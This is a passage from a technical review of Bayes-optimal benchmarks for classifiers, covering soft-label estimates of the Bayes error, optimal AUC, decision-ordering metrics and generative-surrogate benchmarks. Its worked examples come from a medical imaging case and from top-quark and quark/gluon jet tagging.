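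Ushio and colleagues show that soft labels can give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error even when they are perfectly calibrated, although calibration is the obvious remedy for hedging or overconfidence. In the medical example, where the Bayes error is 12%, using the scores of the two calibrated classifiers described earlier as soft labels would give estimates of 50% (the constant 0.5) and 31% (spot brightness alone). Calibrated labels can average over images with different probabilities, so with enough labels the estimate can be too high but not too low. Isotonic calibration, which fits a non-decreasing step function from the soft labels to a set of ordinary labels, works if the soft labels rank the images correctly. This is true of the hedging and overconfident annotators' labels but not of labels from an annotator who looks only at the spot.

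Ishida and colleagues found that the method can go wrong on real data. They estimated the Bayes error from the soft labels in CIFAR-10H, for which about 50 people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and compared it with the test error of a Vision Transformer, a type of image network. The network's error was lower than this supposed minimum in all four of the ways they divided the ten categories into two classes. They first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set, but on a fresh test set its error rose and was still below the estimate. The better explanation is that the two sets of labels come from different processes. The original labels began with searches for named objects, before the pictures were shrunk, while the later annotators saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure. When Ishida and colleagues drew the test labels from the annotators' votes, the network's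 error was equal to the estimate or slightly above it. They applied the same correction to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and found an error of 3.85% for a standard network against an estimated minimum of 3.48%.

An error rate is also a poor target when one class dominates. All four images in the worked example are more likely positive than negative, so the best rule calls every image positive, and a classifier that ignores its input attains the Bayes error of 17.5%. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, therefore extend the method to the AUC. Let q and q′ be the probabilities for two randomly chosen inputs and π the share of positives. Then

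optimal AUC = 1 − E[min{q(1 − q′), q′(1 − q)}] / (2π(1 − π)).

The two products are the probabilities that only the first input is positive and that only the second input is positive. The optimal discriminant ranks the input with the larger q higher, so its probability of misordering the pair is the smaller product. The denominator is the probability that a random pair contains one input of each class. If the four probabilities belong to four equally common kinds of image, the optimal AUC is 0.781. A classifier that ignores its input has an AUC of 0.5, so the AUC distinguishes it from the optimal discriminant, although their error rates are the same. The formula is just as sensitive to bad soft labels, and Ushio and colleagues again use isotonic calibration to correct labels that are distorted but correctly ordered.

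Although the true value is unknown for real data, one can test such an estimate by checking how it responds to a known change. Flipping each true label with probability ρ raises the Bayes error from β to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)β. With ρ = 0.1, for instance, a Bayes error of 17.5% becomes 24%. An estimator that does not follow this relation is unreliable. The 2026 work derives the corresponding relations for the AUC and the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two classes.

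### The best classifier on all inputs and on some of them

The right benchmark depends on the question, because the optimum changes with the inputs. A benchmark for how well training went must use the same inputs as the network. Testing whether a few named observables contain all the useful information requires the restricted optimum, which is the best performance any classifier can achieve with only those observables. The restricted optimum can never exceed the unrestricted one.

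In the medical example, the restricted optimum for spot and exposure is an AUC of 0.881, and the unrestricted optimum is 0.952. Suppose a network that receives all three measurements reaches 0.93. It is 0.022 short of the unrestricted optimum, and it must use the scanner mark, because no function of spot and exposure alone can reach 0.93. A network with an AUC of 0.87 may or may not use the mark, since it could reach that score with spot and exposure alone or by combining the mark with a poor reading of the spot.

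*Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson, 2020) starts from a gap of this kind. The task is to distinguish jets produced by W bosons, heavy particles that decay at once, from jets that began with a quark or gluon. A convolutional network that received an image of each jet did slightly but persistently better than a classifier that combined six standard observables. If the second classifier is close to optimal for its six inputs, which is plausible with so few, the images must contain useful information that the observables miss.

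The ideal and Hotelling observers both receive the whole image, but the Hotelling observer can only compute a weighted sum of the pixels. The gap between them for the randomly placed spot, 0.853 versus 0.508, therefore comes from the restriction to a linear function, not from missing information.

### Small gaps in AUC

The natural measure of distance from the benchmark is the difference in AUC, but it can be misleadingly small. The part of the ROC curve with false positive rates below 1%, which matters most in searches for rare signals, is only 0.01 wide, so it adds at most 0.01 to the AUC.

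A network whose output saturates gives many images the same maximum score. If the optimal classifier for all three measurements in the medical example did this for every image above the threshold at which the false positive rate is 1%, and was otherwise unchanged, its AUC would fall from 0.952 to 0.951. At a true positive rate of 20%, its background rejection would fall from about 1,450 to about 260, because it could only choose at random among the images with the maximum score.

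AUC and background rejection at a fixed true positive rate can move in opposite directions. In *NAE, Statistically*, Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on ordinary quark and gluon jets. Unusual jets have a large reconstruction error, so the error can be used to find jets from top quarks. Further training turned the plain autoencoder into a normalized one, whose reconstruction error is tied to a probability density. The AUC rose from 0.895 to 0.904, but background rejection at a true positive rate of 30% fell from 54 to 40. A supervised classifier reached an AUC of 0.973 and a background rejection of 295.

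The best comparison between a network and the optimum is therefore the ratio of their background rejections at the true positive rate the user needs. Measuring this ratio precisely takes many negative examples. At a rejection of 1,450, a test set of 100,000 healthy images yields only about 69 false positives, so the statistical error of the rejection is about 12%.

### Average decision ordering

Two classifiers can perform equally well and still make different decisions. An AUC of 0.881 means that a classifier misorders 11.9% of the pairs of one positive and one negative, but not which pairs. Faucett and colleagues needed to know whether a simple classifier makes the same decisions as a network, so they introduced the average decision ordering (ADO), the share of such pairs that two classifiers put in the same order. For scores f and g,

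ADO[f, g] = ∫∫ p₁(x) p₀(x′) Θ([f(x) − f(x′)] · [g(x) − g(x′)]) dx dx′,

where x is a positive, x′ is a negative, and Θ is 1 if its argument is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The product in the argument is positive when both scores rank x higher or both rank it lower, so a pair that both classifiers get wrong counts as agreement. The formula is close to that of the AUC, which measures agreement with the true labels. Strictly increasing transformations of either score leave the ADO unchanged, as they should, whereas an ordinary correlation between scores would change. Since anyone can reverse a score, Faucett and colleagues replace an ADO below one half by one minus its value. They go on to use it to search for observables that reproduce a network's decisions.

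In the medical example, the classifier that uses spot and exposure and the one that uses the mark both have an AUC of 0.881. The mark is independent of the other two measurements within each class, so whether one classifier orders a pair correctly has no bearing on whether the other does. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

ADO = 0.881² + 0.119² ≈ 0.79.

Agreement on 79% of pairs is close to the lowest value possible for these two classifiers. Each misorders 11.9% of pairs, so even if they never made the same mistake, they would disagree on 23.8% and the ADO would be 0.762. In general, two classifiers that each have an AUC of *a* must have an ADO of at least 2*a* − 1. An ADO of 0.95 between two networks with AUCs of 0.97 is therefore barely above the minimum of 0.94 and is not evidence that they work alike.

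Each of the two classifiers has an ADO of about 0.89 against the optimal classifier for all three measurements. This shows that both are imperfect, but not that one relies on the lesion and the other on the scanner.

Classifiers with equal AUCs can make different decisions, except at the optimum. Misordering two inputs with different likelihood ratios always lowers the AUC, so a classifier whose AUC exactly equals the optimum must order essentially all such pairs as the likelihood ratio does. The loss in AUC from a misordered pair grows with the difference between its two ratios, so a classifier can misorder many pairs with similar ratios and still have an AUC just below the optimum.

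### Regressing one log-likelihood ratio on another

The AUC and the ADO depend only on order. Someone who uses the numerical value of the likelihood ratio, for example as a weight, also needs its scale to be right. A simple test is to fit a straight line,

log r_reference = m · log r_network + C,

over a set of test inputs. If the network has learned the reference ratio, the slope m is 1, the constant C is 0, and the points lie on the line. A network trained with cubed error, whose odds approach √r, would have a slope of 2, although it orders every pair correctly. A slope below 1 means that the network's ratios are too extreme.

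A slope of 1 has to be read together with the scatter around the line. In the medical example, suppose the reference uses all three measurements while the network uses only spot and exposure. Among the healthy images alone, the slope is exactly 1, because the mark adds an independent term to the reference that does not change the slope, but the correlation is only 0.71. With both classes together, the slope is 1.41 and the correlation rises to 0.84, since both ratios tend to be larger for diseased images. A network can therefore reach a correlation of 0.84 while completely ignoring one of two equally informative sources.

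Das and colleagues used the regression to test whether normalized autoencoders learn probability densities. The reconstruction error of such a network is called its energy, E. Dividing E by a constant T, the temperature, should give the negative logarithm of the density plus a constant. They trained one network on top-quark jets and another on quark and gluon jets. The difference between the two energies, divided by T, should then match the log-likelihood ratio up to the constant C. In a two-dimensional toy problem with known densities, the two matched with a correlation of 0.987. The densities are unknown for jet simulations, so they used the log-likelihood ratio from a supervised classifier that had passed a calibration check as the reference.

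For the jets, many training runs with a learned temperature gave slopes different from 1. Das and colleagues openly state that they then set the temperature by hand to make the slope about 1. Because the slope was chosen this way, only the correlation remains as evidence. It was 0.851 for the standard version and 0.878 for a Bayesian version that also estimates its uncertainty. These values support a roughly linear relation, but they are little higher than the 0.84 from the classifier that leaves out the mark, and calibration does not guarantee that the reference is close to optimal. The slope would count as evidence if it also came out near 1 for a different pair of jet types, at a temperature chosen beforehand.

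## Benchmarks built from generative models, and how to check them

Nobody can look at a jet and judge the probability that a top quark produced it, so soft labels don't help in jet tagging. A generative surrogate offers another way to find the optimum. It produces artificial jets that resemble the simulated ones and whose likelihood ratio can be computed exactly. Two research groups have used surrogates on the same task. One found that the best classifiers let through six times as much background as necessary, while the other found them within a factor of two of the optimum.

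### From a generative model to an exact optimum

The procedure starts by training one generative model on the positives and another on the negatives, with densities p̂₁ and p̂₀ respectively. Both models then produce samples, each labeled with the class of the model that produced it. Evaluating both densities at every sample gives the ratio r̂(x) = p̂₁(x)/p̂₀(x). Finally, ordinary classifiers are trained on some of the samples and compared with r̂ on the rest.

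r̂ is optimal on these samples even if the models fit the original data poorly, because the samples come from p̂₁ and p̂₀. A poor fit only makes the artificial task less like the original one. The difficulty is in transferring the optimum to the original data.

Not every generative model has a density that one can compute. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, rule out two older types, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. An autoregressive model, the type behind large language models, builds a sample piece by piece, and its density is a product of conditional probabilities:

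p̂(x) = p̂(x₁) · p̂(x₂ | x₁) · p̂(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A normalizing flow instead passes Gaussian noise through an invertible function, so its density is that of the noise, corrected for how much the function stretches or compresses volume. Flow matching, a related method, moves each noise point z gradually to a data point x along a learned velocity field u:

log p̂(x) = log q(z) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u dt,

where q is the density of the noise. The divergence ∇·u is positive where neighboring points move apart, which lowers the density.

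Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, used normalizing flows to build benchmarks from images. A flow turns Gaussian noise into images, and the noise has a different mean for each class but the same covariance matrix. The flow is invertible, so the images have the same Bayes error as the Gaussians. For two equally common classes, this error is Φ(−d/2), where d is the Mahalanobis distance between the means. Multiplying the standard deviation of the noise by a temperature τ changes the error to Φ(−d/(2τ)). If d = 5/3, raising τ from 1 to 2 raises the error from 20% to 34%, so one flow can produce both easy and hard tasks. On synthetic versions of standard image collections, strong networks came very close to the optimum in some cases but not others.

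Theisen and colleagues describe their result as the "exact Bayes error of an approximate distribution", a description that applies to every benchmark of this kind. They also warn that a classifier may not have enough training samples to reach the Bayes error.

### A sixfold gap for top jets

In *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024) applied the procedure to jets from top quarks. A top quark decays almost at once, usually into three lighter quarks, so its jet tends to have three prongs. The background consists of jets from lighter quarks and gluons, called QCD jets after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force.

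They first tried a diffusion model, but they could compute its density only approximately and did not trust the resulting ratio to be optimal. They then chose an autoregressive model that treats a jet as a sentence. Each particle is a word, or token, standing for a small range of momenta, and the particles appear in order of decreasing transverse momentum. They trained the models on 10 million top jets and 10 million QCD jets from JetClass, the simulated dataset that Vigl and colleagues also used, and then trained the classifiers on 10 million artificial jets per class.

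All the classifiers, which included several of the best published architectures, performed about equally well. At a true positive rate of 50%, their background rejection was at most about 550, compared with about 3,300 for the exact likelihood ratio.

Geuskens and colleagues then varied the number of training jets from 100 to 10 million per class. One of the classifiers improved only a little from 1 million to 10 million, and they concluded that more data could not close the gap. This inference is shaky because, in the scaling law of Vigl and colleagues, ten times as many jets reduce the data term by only 40%, so slow improvement is normal even for a classifier far from its limit.

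Geuskens and colleagues also shortened the jets, keeping only the first particles in each. With one or two particles, the classifier matched the optimum. It began to fall behind with more than five, while the optimum kept improving up to about 60. They took this as a sign that classifiers fail to capture the full complexity of a jet.

Errors in the surrogate could produce the same pattern. The logarithm of r̂ is a sum with one term per particle, so small errors can accumulate. A constant bias of 0.05 per particle adds up to 2 after 40 particles, which changes the likelihood ratio by a factor of about seven. Longer jets are also harder to learn. With a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, 10 million jets cover the common first particles well, but only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²³ possible sequences of five.

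Geuskens and colleagues checked their surrogate and reported that a classifier could not easily tell the surrogate's jets from the training jets. A later measurement on the 40 particles with the highest transverse momentum gave AUCs of 0.63 for QCD jets and 0.75 for top jets.

### A second surrogate with a small gap

That measurement comes from *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, in which Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025) challenged the conclusion. They built an improved autoregressive model, which they call GPT after the language models of the same design, and limited each jet to its 40 hardest particles. Their classifier was OmniLearn, a large network pretrained on all of JetClass, which they fine-tuned for each comparison.

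The gap remained large over a wide range of true positive rates, where the optimal discriminant for the GPT jets had more than ten times OmniLearn's background rejection. Yet OmniLearn separated the classes about equally well on the GPT jets and the original JetClass jets. Pang and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Classifiers may miss information present in the original jets, or the GPT models may add differences between the classes that the original jets lack and that classifiers cannot learn.

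They then trained a flow-matching model called EPiC-FM, which treats a jet as an unordered cloud of particles and does not sort momenta into bins. At a true positive rate of 50%, its optimal background rejection was within a factor of two of OmniLearn's. Better architectures and more data have recently brought gains of similar size. This result is also ambiguous, because EPiC-FM may blur real differences between the classes, making the optimum too low.

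### The surrogate-reference test

The obstacle is that nobody knows the true optimum for JetClass. Pang and colleagues got around it by letting one surrogate play the part of the original data for the other:

1. Train EPiC-FM on the top and QCD jets of JetClass.
2. Draw jets of both classes from EPiC-FM and compute their exact likelihood ratio. Its ROC curve is the true optimum for these jets.
3. Train new GPT models on the EPiC-FM jets, as if these were the original data.
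4. Draw jets from the new GPT models and compute the optimum from the GPT densities.
5. Compare the two optimal curves, which should coincide if the GPT models are faithful.

The GPT curve was far above the true curve, by about as much as it had exceeded the classifiers in the original comparison. OmniLearn's curve was close to the true one. On these jets, the gap between GPT and the classifier arose because the GPT models exaggerated the separation between the classes, not because the classifier performed poorly.

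The same setup can be used to check another common tool, the two-sample test, which uses a classifier to try to distinguish a model's samples from the model's training data. The table gives the AUCs for several such comparisons. "Binned" jets have had their momenta rounded to the GPT bins and then scattered at random within them.

| Comparison | Score | AUC, QCD jets | AUC, top jets |
|---|---|---|---|
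| JetClass and GPT | OmniLearn | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Binned JetClass and GPT | OmniLearn | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| JetClass and EPiC-FM | OmniLearn | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Binned EPiC-FM and GPT | OmniLearn | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Binned EPiC-FM and GPT | Exact likelihood ratio | 0.56 | 0.64 |

OmniLearn separates GPT jets from JetClass jets almost perfectly, but it separates binned JetClass jets from the original ones just as easily, so the near-perfect separation is due to the binning. *GalaxyFlow* (2022), a paper on simulated star catalogs, warns that such a physically irrelevant "tell" can push the AUC to 1 for a perfectly usable model. The binning does not explain the inflated optimum, because rounding discards information and so cannot make the classes easier to separate. Pang and colleagues found that it made them slightly harder to separate.

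The last two rows show the opposite failure. For top jets, the exact AUC is 0.64 but OmniLearn reached only 0.56, so it detected less than half of the detectable difference. An AUC near 0.5 from a trained classifier is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate is faithful. This weakens both the original check by Geuskens and colleagues and the case for EPiC-FM, which Pang and colleagues validated with OmniLearn.

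The test supports one of Pang and colleagues' conclusions better than the other. The conclusion that GPT models can create artificial separation requires only that EPiC-FM produce jets of roughly realistic complexity. The claim that today's classifiers are near the limit for JetClass requires much more, because EPiC-FM must preserve nearly all the differences between top and QCD jets. Pang and colleagues say that EPiC-FM was "far from perfect" and that both it and OmniLearn may miss subtle features. They suggest repeating the study with a more expressive surrogate, which might reveal a gap between the classifiers and the limit.

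### How small errors inflate the optimum

Pang and colleagues use a ten-dimensional Gaussian example to show how sensitive the optimum is. The negatives have mean 0 in every dimension, the positives have mean 1, and all variances are 1, so the class means are d = √10 ≈ 3.16 apart. At a true positive rate of 50%, the threshold lies at the mean of the positives, d standard deviations above the mean of the negatives, so the background rejection is 1/Φ(−d), or about 1,280.

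If the surrogates place each mean 0.1 too far out in every dimension, at −0.1 and 1.1, the distance grows by a fifth, to 3.79, and the rejection rises to about 13,500. The table also shows a case with the same error in the opposite direction.

| Error in each mean, per dimension | d | Background rejection at 50% true positive rate | AUC, original and shifted samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 1,280 | 0.50 |
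| 0.1 outward | 3.79 | 13,500 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 inward | 2.53 | 175 | 0.59 |

Both errors give the same two-sample AUC, although one raises the rejection more than tenfold and the other lowers it by a factor of seven. The AUC measures how far a surrogate is from the data, whereas the benchmark depends on the direction of the error. EPiC-FM can therefore give a more believable optimum than GPT, even if its two-sample AUC is worse than GPT's against binned jets. For the same reason, a blurred surrogate remains possible.

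Some serious errors barely affect the two-sample AUC. Suppose one QCD jet in 550 is top-like enough to score above the threshold, but only one in 3,300 of the surrogate's QCD jets is. If the surrogate is otherwise correct, the best possible two-sample AUC is 0.5008, even though the benchmark is wrong by a factor of six.

Pang and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the inflation in the GPT models. The medical example shows how it could. Suppose one surrogate has memorized 1,000 diseased images and another 1,000 healthy ones, and both produce near-copies. Almost every sample then closely resembles a memorized image of its own class, so the exact likelihood ratio separates the classes nearly perfectly, although the Bayes error of the real task is 12%. A classifier trained on a few hundred samples finds only the broad trends because it cannot learn the individual memorized images. With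 100,000 samples, it trains on about 50 near-copies of each image and can start to learn them.

The experiments fit this account. The GPT models' loss on the training jets fell below their loss on validation jets almost immediately, while EPiC-FM's two losses stayed close. Pang and colleagues also trained surrogates on between 100,000 and 10 million jets per class, and measured the background rejection at a true positive rate of 80%. With fewer training jets, the optimal rejection for the GPT models rose by orders of magnitude. OmniLearn always trained on 800,000 artificial jets per class, and its rejection stayed roughly constant until the GPT models' training sets were smaller than that. It then rose too, though far less than the optimum. For EPiC-FM, the optimal rejection and OmniLearn's rejection rose only mildly and stayed close to each other.

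The original jets have a single optimum, which cannot depend on how many of them were used to train a surrogate. The dependence on training size is therefore strong evidence against the GPT benchmark, even if the mechanism is uncertain. Pang and colleagues speculate that the dependence arises because networks struggle to learn fine-grained patterns. They also caution that finding no overfitting in EPiC-FM does not prove there is none.

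### The reply and other evidence

Koller and Reyes-González, the second of whom also worked on the original study, have since extended the autoregressive method to jets from W, Z and Higgs bosons, again with QCD jets as the background. The large gap for top jets remained, but the gaps for the other three were much smaller and in some cases nearly closed. Koller and Reyes-González suggest that these three kinds of jet resemble QCD jets more closely than top jets do, and so contain less information that a classifier could miss.

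The sensitivity that Pang and colleagues describe would produce the same pattern. If the class means in the Gaussian example were only 1.5 apart, the same outward error would raise the rejection from 15 to 61, a factor of four instead of more than ten. The small gaps therefore don't show which explanation is right for top jets, but they make it less likely that autoregressive surrogates inflate results on every task.

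Koller and Reyes-González report that their loss curves, shown for top and Higgs jets, give no evidence of "conventional" overfitting. This need not contradict Pang and colleagues, whose GPT models showed no conventional overfitting either, if that means a rising validation loss. The validation loss of those models was still slowly falling while its gap to the training loss widened. Koller and Reyes-González accept that the estimated limit can depend on the choice and quality of the surrogate. They claim no definitive value for the limit and plan to study how it changes with more training data.

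Members of both groups worked together on *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (Amram, Faroughy and colleagues, 2026), which trained autoregressive models on about 180 million real jets from the CMS experiment. Even small models came close to the lowest loss the fit allowed, and more data had little measurable effect. The jets have no class labels, so the study does not measure the optimum for top tagging. It does suggest that average loss is an insensitive check on a surrogate, because the loss can level off while the surrogate still poorly models the rare jets that determine background rejection.

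Two other lines of evidence do not use surrogates. Vigl and colleagues trained a network on 100 million JetClass jets, with only the momenta of up to 40 particles as input, and found that its ROC curve was compatible with OmniLearn's in the study by Pang and colleagues. Extrapolating their scaling law to unlimited data gives a better curve, so some room for improvement probably remains. In *More QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning*, Larkoski (2026) declines to say which group is right, but roughly estimates from theory that the background rejection is between about 1,000 and 10,000, a range too wide to settle a dispute about a factor of six.

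The rejection of 3,300 is not currently a reliable estimate of what a perfect top tagger could achieve. The evidence for a small gap is better, but it depends on a surrogate model, and a classifier can partly distinguish that model's jets from the originals.

### Checks before blaming the classifier

The gap between a classifier and a surrogate's optimum counts against the classifier, or supports a conclusion about interpretability, only if the benchmark is sound. The density calculation is the easiest part to check. An autoregressive model multiplies known probabilities, but flow matching approximates an integral in steps. Pang and colleagues obtained consistent ROC curves with 300 and 1,000 steps, and they recovered the known curve for a pair of ten-dimensional Gaussians. That Gaussian test, with d = 2.53 and a rejection of 175, was easier than top tagging, which has 120 dimensions (40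 particles with three numbers each).

The next step is to compare generated samples with the data, separately for each class. A two-sample test needs a control in which both samples come from the same source. In *L2LFlows* (2023), a study of simulated particle detectors, this control gave the expected AUC of 0.5. The study also varied the number of training samples, which matters because a classifier trained on too few may miss real differences.

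In addition to the AUC, the test classifier's scores provide an estimate, through the likelihood ratio trick, of the true density divided by the model's density at each point. This weight should be close to 1 everywhere. *Jet Diffusion versus JetGPT* (2023) examined these weights for three kinds of generative model. Most were close to 1, but all three models also had a cluster of extremely small weights, which belong to events that the models produce far too often.

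Other tests give more weight to such extremes. The New Physics Learning Machine trains a model to estimate the likelihood ratio between samples and data, and uses that ratio as the test statistic. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) explains that highly anomalous points count for more in this statistic than in classification accuracy, which weights every point equally. However, simple classification measures did better on one benchmark, possibly because the sample was small. Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, tested the method on Gaussian mixtures of increasing dimension and on a generator of collision events. Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025), in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, compared it with several alternatives. Koller and Reyes-González plan to apply such tests to their surrogates.

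A surrogate can pass all of these tests and still misrepresent the separation between the classes, so the separation needs its own check. The same classifier should perform equally well whether it is trained and tested on the original data or on the surrogate's samples. Equal performance rules out large, smooth errors but not fine-grained ones, since OmniLearn performed equally well on JetClass and GPT jets.

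One can look for those by retraining the surrogates on different amounts of data and with different random starting weights. The optimum should stabilize as the training set grows. If it is still changing at the largest size available, it can't yet serve as a benchmark. The surrogate-reference test adds a comparison with a known answer. It is most convincing when the reference is a different type of model that has passed the other checks, because two surrogates of the same type may share errors.

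A fair comparison also requires training the classifier well. Geuskens and colleagues used the published settings of each architecture without further tuning. A surrogate can supply as many training samples as the computing budget allows, so one check is to train with more samples and better settings. If that closes the gap, the cause was the training rather than a limit of the architecture. Another check is to train the same classifier on a comparable synthetic task with known densities. If it falls short there too, at least part of the original gap is due to the classifier.

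The threshold used to measure the gap matters, as it does for any benchmark. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Top Taggers from JetClass to a Full-Simulation Z′ → tt̄ Search* (2026) found that taggers with similar AUCs differed by up to a factor of 3.3 in the statistical significance they gave a signal at a threshold that let through only one background jet in 1,000.

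## Reading the optimal discriminant itself

A benchmark measures how well the best classifier performs, but doesn't show what it computes. A generative surrogate helps little, because its densities also come from black-box networks. Someone has to write the likelihood ratio in a form people can read, which requires a theory of how the data arise.

In the medical example, the theory is complete. If all three measurements average 0 in healthy images, then

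log r = 2.78 · (spot − 0.8 · exposure) + 1.67 · mark − 2.78.

A radiologist can read this term by term. The bracket is the spot brightness corrected for exposure, and the next term is the shortcut, with its weight shown explicitly. For jets, physicists can solve the theory of the strong force only approximately, so each of their formulas holds only where its approximations hold.

### Top jets against bottom jets

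Larkoski (2024), in *Systematic Interpretability and the Likelihood for Boosted Top Quark Identification*, derived an approximate likelihood ratio for top jets without training a network. A top quark almost always decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W usually decays into two lighter quarks. He therefore considers only jets that meet four requirements:

1. The mass of the jet is close to that of the top quark, about 172 GeV. (The gigaelectronvolt, GeV, serves particle physicists as a unit of both energy and mass.)
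2. The jet contains at least three hard subjets, which are energetic, well-separated clusters of particles.
3. Exactly one of these subjets contains a bottom quark, which detectors can recognize with high accuracy.
4. The other two have a combined mass close to that of the W boson, about 80 GeV.

A top jet meets these requirements almost automatically. A background jet, which begins with a bottom quark, passes only if the quark happens to emit an energetic gluon, the gluon splits in two, and the resulting masses fall within the required windows. Each branching contributes a factor of α/2π, where α, the strength of the strong force, is about 0.1, so the probability of both is roughly 1 in 4,000. After allowing for the different ways the branchings can happen and the width of the mass windows, Larkoski estimates that about one bottom jet in 1,000 passes.

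Once the two masses are fixed, three numbers describe the arrangement of the subjets. To the lowest order of approximation, both densities have known formulas. Their exact ratio is complicated, so Larkoski replaced it with a simpler score. Turned over so that high values indicate a top jet, and without its constant factors, the score is

(1 − z) · [m_W²(m_t² − m_W²) + 2 s₁s₂].

Here m_t and m_W are the masses of the top quark and the W boson, z is the bottom subjet's share of the jet's energy, and s₁ and s₂ are the squared masses of the bottom subjet combined with each of the other two subjets.

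The factor 1 − z is the share of energy outside the bottom subjet. In a bottom jet, that energy belongs to the emitted gluon. Low-energy gluons are the most common, so the bottom subjet tends to keep most of the energy. In a top jet, the bottom subjet's share is spread evenly between 0 and 78%, as Larkoski shows in his 2026 lectures. The bracket describes the decay of the top quark. Since the sum of s₁ and s₂ is fixed, their product is largest when they are equal, which is also the most probable arrangement in a top decay.

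A balanced jet whose bottom subjet has 30% of the energy scores about six times as high as a jet whose bottom subjet has 75% and whose s₁ is only 5% of the sum. Over the whole allowed range, 1 − z varies by a factor of 4.6 and the bracket by a factor of 2.8, so the energy share affects the score more than the bracket does.

Larkoski then simulated jets with transverse momenta above 1,000 GeV and applied the requirements one after another.

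| Requirement | Top jets left | Bottom jets left |
|---|---|---|
| Three subjets, one with a bottom quark | 14,791 (100%) | 653,297 (100%) |
| Jet mass between 150 and 200 GeV | 77.6% | 6.1% |
| Mass of the other two between 60 and 100 GeV | 62.8% | 1.3% |

The requirements alone give a background rejection of about 75 at a true positive rate of 63%. The estimate was 1,000, thirteen times as high. The width of the mass windows doesn't explain the difference, because putting the simulated windows into Larkoski's formula still gives about 1,000. He suspects the difference comes from jets in which the gluon splits into two further gluons. The number of such jets depends on how one defines jets and subjets, which the estimate doesn't account for. He also notes that published top taggers reach rejections of about 1,000, but given this discrepancy, their agreement with the estimate may be partly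 luck.

The score did better than the estimate. Among the top jets that passed, its distribution closely matched the calculated one. Among the bottom jets, its distribution was somewhat broader than calculated and differed more from the top jets' distribution. Pairs of gluons are again the likely reason, since the calculation covered only gluons that split into a quark and an antiquark.

The next order of approximation adds one low-energy gluon to the jet. Where the gluon goes depends on the flow of color, the charge of the strong force. The W boson has no color, so in a top jet the two quarks from its decay are connected to each other by color, and extra radiation tends to fall between them. In a bottom jet, the radiation tends to fall between the bottom subjet and the other two. Larkoski turned this difference into a second observable and combined it with the score, but the AUC changed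 by only about 1%. He explains that top and bottom quarks carry the same total color, so their radiation at wide angles looks alike. The observable may also be a poor one, or the simulation may not model the flow of color accurately enough.

He concludes that there is a hard limit on how well anyone can separate these classes. But the limit applies only to separation based on the flow of energy in the jet. As he acknowledges, particle counts and electric charge, which the calculation leaves out, might improve the separation considerably. The limit is also specific to bottom jets that pass the requirements, whereas most top taggers are trained on a background of all QCD jets, for which the likelihood ratio is a different function.

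The calculation is also relevant to the quality of simulated training data. Common simulation programs build a jet from successive two-way branchings and assume that each has a much smaller mass than the one before. This assumption is poor for top quark decay because the W boson has almost half the mass of the top quark. When Larkoski used it to compute the bottom-jet density, the best possible separation was worse than with the full formula.

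### Particle count as an approximate optimum

For quark and gluon jets, the likelihood ratio can be even simpler. Bright-Thonney, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Quark/Gluon Identification with Ratios of Likelihoods*, derive it under the assumption that the original quark or gluon emits low-energy gluons independently of one another. The probability of an emission with energy share z at angle θ is then

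dP = (2αC/π) · (dz/z) · (dθ/θ),

where C is 4/3 for a quark and 3 for a gluon. In the ratio of the two probabilities, everything cancels except C. Each emission therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 ÷ 4/3 = 2.25, whatever its energy and angle, and for a jet with n emissions

r = K · 2.25ⁿ.

The constant K depends on the average number of emissions from each kind of jet. Suppose that quark jets have four on average and gluon jets nine. Then K is e⁻⁵, and r is 0.87 for a jet with six emissions and 1.97 for a jet with seven. The ratio increases with n, so the number of emissions is an optimal discriminant, and knowing where they went adds nothing.

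In *A Theory of Quark vs. Gluon Discrimination*, Larkoski and Metodiev (2019) had already found that observables sensitive to every emission in a jet are optimal.

Bright-Thonney and colleagues also show that when emissions carry more energy, the optimum becomes a weighted count, in which each emission's weight depends on its energy share. With five kinds of quark, an emission that takes 30% of the energy counts about 9% more than a very soft one, so the plain count remains a good approximation. In simulations that stop before quarks and gluons turn into the particles a detector records, observables of this kind matched or nearly matched the performance of a deep network.

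A detector cannot count emissions directly. *Looking inside jets* (2019) specifies that the optimal count includes only primary emissions, those from the original quark or gluon, because later emissions are the same in quark and gluon jets. The particles in a real jet come from both primary and later emissions, and from the conversion into detectable particles, which the derivation does not cover. Bright-Thonney and colleagues found that this conversion considerably reduces the power of their observables. The number of particles also grows with the jet's momentum, so a given count is weaker evidence for a gluon in a more energetic jet. Budhraja and colleagues therefore compute the likelihood ratio of the count at each momentum. This separates quark and gluon jets slightly better than the raw count does in the lowest momentum ranges they studied.

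### Smearing the likelihood

When no formula is available, it may still be possible to find out what kind of detail the optimum depends on. Larkoski (2025), in *A Step Toward Interpretability*, does this by deliberately blurring the two densities. He averages each one over all jets within a distance ε of the jet of interest, then takes the ratio:

r(x | ε) = ∫ p₁(x′) Θ(ε − d(x, x′)) dx′ / ∫ p₀(x′) Θ(ε − d(x, x′)) dx′.

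Here d is the distance between two jets, and Θ is the step function from the ADO formula. When the samples of the two classes are the same size, evaluating the formula requires only counting nearby jets. If 30 gluon jets and 10 quark jets lie within ε of a jet, the smeared gluon-to-quark ratio is 3.

Two jets closer together than ε have nearly the same smeared ratio, so a large ε removes fine detail. If discrimination improved sharply when ε fell below, say, 20 GeV, the classes would have to differ in some structure at about that energy.

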